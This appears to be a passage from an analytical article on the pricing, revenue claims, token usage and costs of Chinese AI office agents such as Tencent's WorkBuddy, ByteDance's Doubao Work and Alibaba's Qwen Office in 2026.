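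Qwen Office has offered plans at 78 and 158 yuan since public testing began in August. New users received 2,000 credits and could collect another 500 to 2,000 each day they logged in during the first week. IT168 lists the prices of the paid plans but not how many credits each includes.

Alibaba also sells an office assistant inside its Qwen app, with separate plans at 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month. They provide 2, 5 and 20 times the free allowance, according to 南方都市报's *千问推出办公助理付费服务* (2026). Someone who wants Alibaba's help with a slide deck can therefore pay 19 yuan in Qwen or 78 in another Alibaba program, but neither price specifies how many decks are covered.

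Doubao Work's personal prices after the free month are less certain. The best guide is the paid edition of Doubao, which has three plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities*. These plans already covered agent tasks such as operating a computer and running scheduled jobs. But ByteDance set the prices in June, two months before Doubao Work existed, so Doubao Work's plans may differ.

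### Why 198 yuan isn't always the same price

The three company plans each cost 198 yuan per person per month, but they aren't equally expensive, because that price buys an allowance of work that each company measures in its own unit.

A plan with more credits can cover less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supplier's plan includes 2,000 credits a month and another's includes 4,000. If a client report uses 50 credits in the first product and 200 in the second, the first plan covers 40 reports a month and the second covers 20.

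The choice of model also affects how long a plan's allowance lasts. Doubao labels each model with a multiplier that shows how fast it uses up the allowance (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*). An employee who always picks the strongest model could run out in the second week on a plan that lasts a colleague the whole month.

Tencent's price per credit varies across its plans and products. The 700-yuan personal plan charges 0.014 yuan per credit, while the 198-yuan company plan charges about 0.10 yuan, seven times as much. Tencent Cloud's *Price details* (2026), the international price list for CodeBuddy, lists 2,000 credits for 10 dollars, about a third of the company plan's price per credit. A credit may not buy the same amount of work in each case. Even so, companies are paying for more than computing, since their plan also includes permissions, security and a record of what the agent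 did.

If a supplier charged only for computing, 198 yuan a month would cover 17 tasks at 11.16 yuan each, the average cost with Qwen4-Max in Alibaba's evaluation. It would cover nearly 400 at the half-yuan that one founder estimated for a simple OpenClaw task. Because the range is so wide, a buyer would do better to run 20 typical jobs in each product and compare how much they used up.

Some customers have begun to manage their token use closely. 郑 reports that the retailer Suning studied records of its agents' work, adjusted their instructions, models and tools, and cut token use by 10%. At the network equipment maker H3C, staff have 1.3 million exchanges with WorkBuddy a day, and managers have started changing how they share out tokens.

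### DingTalk's bundles

Alibaba has largely stopped pricing Qwen Office separately for DingTalk customers. On 23 September DingTalk introduced four paid versions, which DoNews' *Agent进公司，钉钉拿出四个新版本* (2026) roughly matches to how deeply a company wants to use agents in its business. The Basic and Advanced versions are for up to 1,000 people who mostly need help with everyday office work. The two higher versions have no limit on the number of people and add security, connections to other systems and more control over the agent.

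All four versions include Qwen Office, with free credits that depend on the version and the number of employees. DingTalk also now includes its Office suite and advanced AI tables, which it used to sell separately. The new terms began to take effect on 21 October, but existing customers keep their old terms until their contracts expire.

Bundling makes the agent easy to buy, because a company that already pays for DingTalk doesn't need a second contract. It also makes Qwen Office's revenue hard to measure. If a factory upgrades its DingTalk plan for better security and its staff ignore the agent, Alibaba can still present the sale as AI revenue. 郑 argues that Tencent, by contrast, must show that WorkBuddy is worth paying for separately when competitors are including agents in software that companies already have.

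### The November revenue

ByteDance published its figures at 19:57, three minutes before Tencent's earnings call began. 钛媒体's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) interprets the timing as an attempt to upstage Tencent, which had never disclosed WorkBuddy's revenue. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, then told analysts that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue was over 500 million dollars, more than double that of Tencent Meeting.

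Converted at the same exchange rate, Tencent's figure is about 3.3 billion yuan and ByteDance's is 2 billion, but the companies calculated them differently. Tencent took seven days of sales to all customers, including individuals who bought credits once, and scaled them up to a year. ByteDance counted only recurring revenue (normally subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue) from business customers, so its figure excludes anything individuals pay for Doubao Work. WorkBuddy probably earns more, but its lead may be smaller than the difference between these figures.

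Dividing 500 million dollars by 52 gives about 9.6 million dollars, or 64 million yuan, for the week that Tencent measured. One week is a short period to judge a business by, because a single large order can distort the total. A company that bought a year of seats for 10,000 employees at 198 yuan a month each would pay nearly 24 million yuan, over a third of the week's total if Tencent counted the whole payment at once. Tencent didn't explain how it treats such orders.

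The timing may also have helped. WorkBuddy's free use of Hy3 ended on 15 November, three days before the call, so people who had never needed credits now had a reason to buy some. The rush to try Hy4 earlier that month may also have added to sales. Only some of that spending will last. The growth itself is clear, because Lau also said third-quarter revenue was over five times second-quarter revenue, and a quarter's revenue is much harder to distort than a week's. He gave no amount for either period.

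东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) reports Lau's explanation of WorkBuddy's revenue. The free version attracts users, and the heaviest users then buy more tokens. Some spend 40,000 yuan a month, as much as a company would pay for about 200 seats. Around 7,000 such customers would produce WorkBuddy's entire annualised revenue. There are surely far fewer, but a small group could still account for much of the total.

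Lau compared this with Chinese online games, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上*. Games earned much more once companies let people play free and sold them items, because keen players could spend as much as they liked. The comparison describes WorkBuddy's pricing well but is less reassuring about profit, because a game company can sell more copies of a virtual item at almost no cost, whereas Tencent has to run its processors for every token it sells.

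### Does ByteDance's figure include Feishu?

If every business customer paid 198 yuan a month for each seat, 2 billion yuan a year would come from about 842,000 seats. That is under 3% of Feishu's 30 million monthly users, which is believable for a product three months old. The real number could be well above or below that, because large customers often negotiate discounts and some will have bought extra usage. A company can also pay for seats that nobody uses.

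The calculation also assumes that all the revenue comes from Doubao Work. ByteDance described the figure as revenue from business customers but did not explain how it counts sales of Feishu and Doubao Work together. 中财网's *豆包工作ARR破20亿 飞书+火山引擎协同加速变现* (2026) says that existing Feishu customers are becoming paying Doubao Work customers, but not whether the figure includes their Feishu subscriptions.

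Feishu's own revenue helps narrow this down. It was over 3 billion yuan in 2025, and 吴 reports that it more than doubled year on year in the second quarter of 2026. Recurring revenue also grew unusually fast. 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026) describes its growth in the first half as a record, and 钛媒体's *飞书发布8.0及团队智能体豆包工作伙伴* (2026) puts the growth rate at 2.5 times that of a year earlier. (This means that the rate was 2.5 times as high, and not that the revenue was.)

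Feishu's subscriptions should therefore be worth well over 3 billion yuan a year in total by now. ByteDance could have announced a much bigger number by including them, and it had a strong incentive to do so three minutes before Tencent's call. So the 2 billion figure almost certainly leaves out most of them.

The 2 billion yuan figure could still include revenue that isn't new business for Doubao Work. ByteDance may count the full price of a contract that covers both Doubao Work and another product. It may also count payments from existing customers of aily, Feishu's older agent product, which joined the Doubao Work range as Doubao Work Partner, released on 15 September. Doubao Work's new business could therefore be noticeably less than 2 billion yuan, but no public information shows by how much.

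Alibaba has published no revenue figure for Qwen Office. In July, before the product opened to the public, Wu said its commercialisation was still at an early stage. Alibaba does report a broader AI revenue figure, but it combines software with computing power and projects for whole industries, so it doesn't show what Qwen Office earns.

### Ten million tokens a day

Tencent reported in its third-quarter 2026 results that WorkBuddy's more than 10 million daily users together consume over 100 trillion tokens a day. That averages about 10 million tokens each, more text than most people read in a year.

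People read or write hardly any of these tokens. An agent rereads its material at every step, so a task with 50 steps and 100,000 tokens of material uses 5 million tokens, and two such tasks make up the daily average. Agents that companies run in the cloud around the clock add to the total without adding users. The typical user probably consumes far less than the customers spending 40,000 yuan a month, so the average is a poor guide to typical use.

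Tencent calls WorkBuddy China's largest AI application based on its token count. By that measure, an agent that reads the same file 50 times looks more successful than one that needs to read it only twice. Customers want the more efficient agent, and so does Tencent when users aren't paying, because it then has to cover the computing costs itself.

At 500 million dollars a year, WorkBuddy brings in about 9 million yuan a day, or roughly 0.09 yuan for every million tokens and 0.90 yuan for each daily user. To break even on computing alone, Tencent has to supply the 10 million tokens each user consumes a day for less than 0.90 yuan. This isn't impossible, because Tencent can process repeated text cheaply by storing and reusing earlier work, but any margin would be small. The estimate combines token use from early November with mid-November sales, and both of Tencent's figures are minimums.

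Tencent is trying to lower the cost. Its smaller model, Hy4 Flash, sells for a twentieth of the price of Hy4, and Lau hopes that people will start with it and move up when their work gets harder. 时代财经's *如何保持在AI生产力赛道的领先身位？* (2026) reports that Tong repeatedly mentions customers' return on investment, which he wants to raise by cutting the cost of tokens and giving the agent more of a company's context. Tencent's use of outside models limits how much it can save. Lau said WorkBuddy was the largest buyer of nearly all of China's open-source models, so part of what users pay presumably goes to the companies that made them.

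### What AI is costing Tencent

New AI products reduced Tencent's adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter and by about 15.2 billion in the third. The third-quarter profit was 68.1 billion yuan, 6% lower than a year before. Without those products it would have been 83.3 billion, an increase of 8%.

These figures, including the 15.2 billion yuan, are net of the products' revenue. If WorkBuddy had sold at its November rate for the whole quarter, it would have brought in about 0.8 billion yuan. The total includes the cost of training models that Tencent's other products also use, and of running Yuanbao for people who pay nothing, so it can't all be attributed to WorkBuddy.

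Advertising probably explains little of the increase. Lau admitted that Yuanbao had missed its targets and said Tencent had sharply cut spending on the product. Selling and marketing costs rose only 0.7 billion yuan from a year earlier, despite WorkBuddy's summer campaign. General and administrative costs, which at Tencent include research and development, rose 9.8 billion. Most of the money seems to be going into developing and running AI, and that spending is harder to cut than a giveaway once customers depend on the AI.

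Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, over six times as much as a year earlier, but most of it will reduce profit only gradually, as the equipment ages. Advance payments for computing power pushed free cash flow to minus 69.1 billion yuan, and Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September. Much of this capacity will also serve cloud customers and other products.

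Lau compared the spending to building a factory that can produce tokens for years. He expects that by 2028 equipment will be much cheaper and models will need less computing, so results will improve markedly from then on. Tencent's shares still fell 6% the day after the results, and 新浪科技's *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (2026) reports that the company had already lost 37% of its market value since the start of the year.

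ByteDance is private and publishes much less. Doubao Work's revenue of two billion yuan a year is about 5.5 million yuan a day, well short of the tens of millions that computing for the Doubao chatbot reportedly costs each day. 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) cites a securities firm's estimate that all of ByteDance's AI services cost between 132 million and 240 million yuan a day in May. The same article puts the annualised revenue of ByteDance's model business at 4 billion dollars in July, mostly from companies that buy access to the models. Doubao Work's revenue is around 7% of that, and the two figures may include some of the same money.

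ByteDance can therefore afford to run Doubao Work at a loss for some time, and Tencent can do the same with WorkBuddy. Tong said in October that Tencent hadn't set the WorkBuddy team a definite revenue target.

### Will Chinese companies keep paying?

Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI company AInnovation, told Yicai Global in August that Chinese companies haven't fully formed the habit of paying for software subscriptions. American companies have, he said, so an agent there can take over from the people who operate the software. Chinese companies buy to cut costs, and an agent has to become part of a particular business process before it does that.

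WorkBuddy's November revenue is evidence against the broadest version of the doubt, that Chinese companies won't pay for office software. Its annualised 3.3 billion yuan is slightly more than Feishu earned in all of 2025 and not far below DingTalk's 4 billion, although it is based on one good week, which may be hard to sustain for a year. Feishu's rapid growth also suggests that Chinese companies have become more willing to pay than their reputation implies.

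WorkBuddy may have partly avoided the problem Zhang described. A company that dislikes paying every month for software its staff might not use can buy credits and pay for the work it gets. Individuals can also buy credits without needing approval, and an employee who has found the agent useful can persuade a company to buy a plan better than a salesperson can.

But Zhang's main point was about results, and revenue from the first few months isn't enough to judge them. Companies often try new technology with money they would never commit permanently. Doubao Work had been on sale for less than three months in November, so no one-year contract had come up for renewal. Tencent reports that WorkBuddy's retention and payment rates are high and rising fast, but it doesn't give figures.

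An ordinary office worker doesn't need to save much time to justify the price. If an hour of that person's time costs the employer 50 yuan, a 198-yuan seat pays for itself by saving four hours a month, after allowing for the time spent checking the agent's work. But four hours spread across a month don't reduce the wage bill. The employer gains only if the worker does something useful with them, or if the agent takes over a job the company was paying someone else to do, as with the business processes Zhang describes.

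Individuals seem willing to pay, but perhaps not very much. 定焦One reported that in a survey by iiMedia, a Chinese research firm, nearly 60% of people who used office agents were willing to pay for one, and over 30% were waiting to see. Those answers did not commit anyone to paying. Jiang Qingyun told the same outlet in July that many WorkBuddy users stayed within the free allowance or bought small amounts of credit, while people ready to spend heavily chose foreign products such as Codex. WorkBuddy's 40,000-yuan customers suggest that this has begun to change.

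iiMedia also forecasts that China's AI agent market will grow from 80.4 billion yuan in 2025 to 696.8 billion in 2030, or about 54% a year. News reports on office agents often quote these numbers, but they can't describe office agents alone. WorkBuddy and Doubao Work together were selling at a rate of about 5.3 billion yuan a year in November 2026, less than 7% of what iiMedia says the market was already worth in 2025, before either product existed. Most of the 80.4 billion must have come from other kinds of software and services, so the forecast could prove exactly right without office agents ever making a profit.
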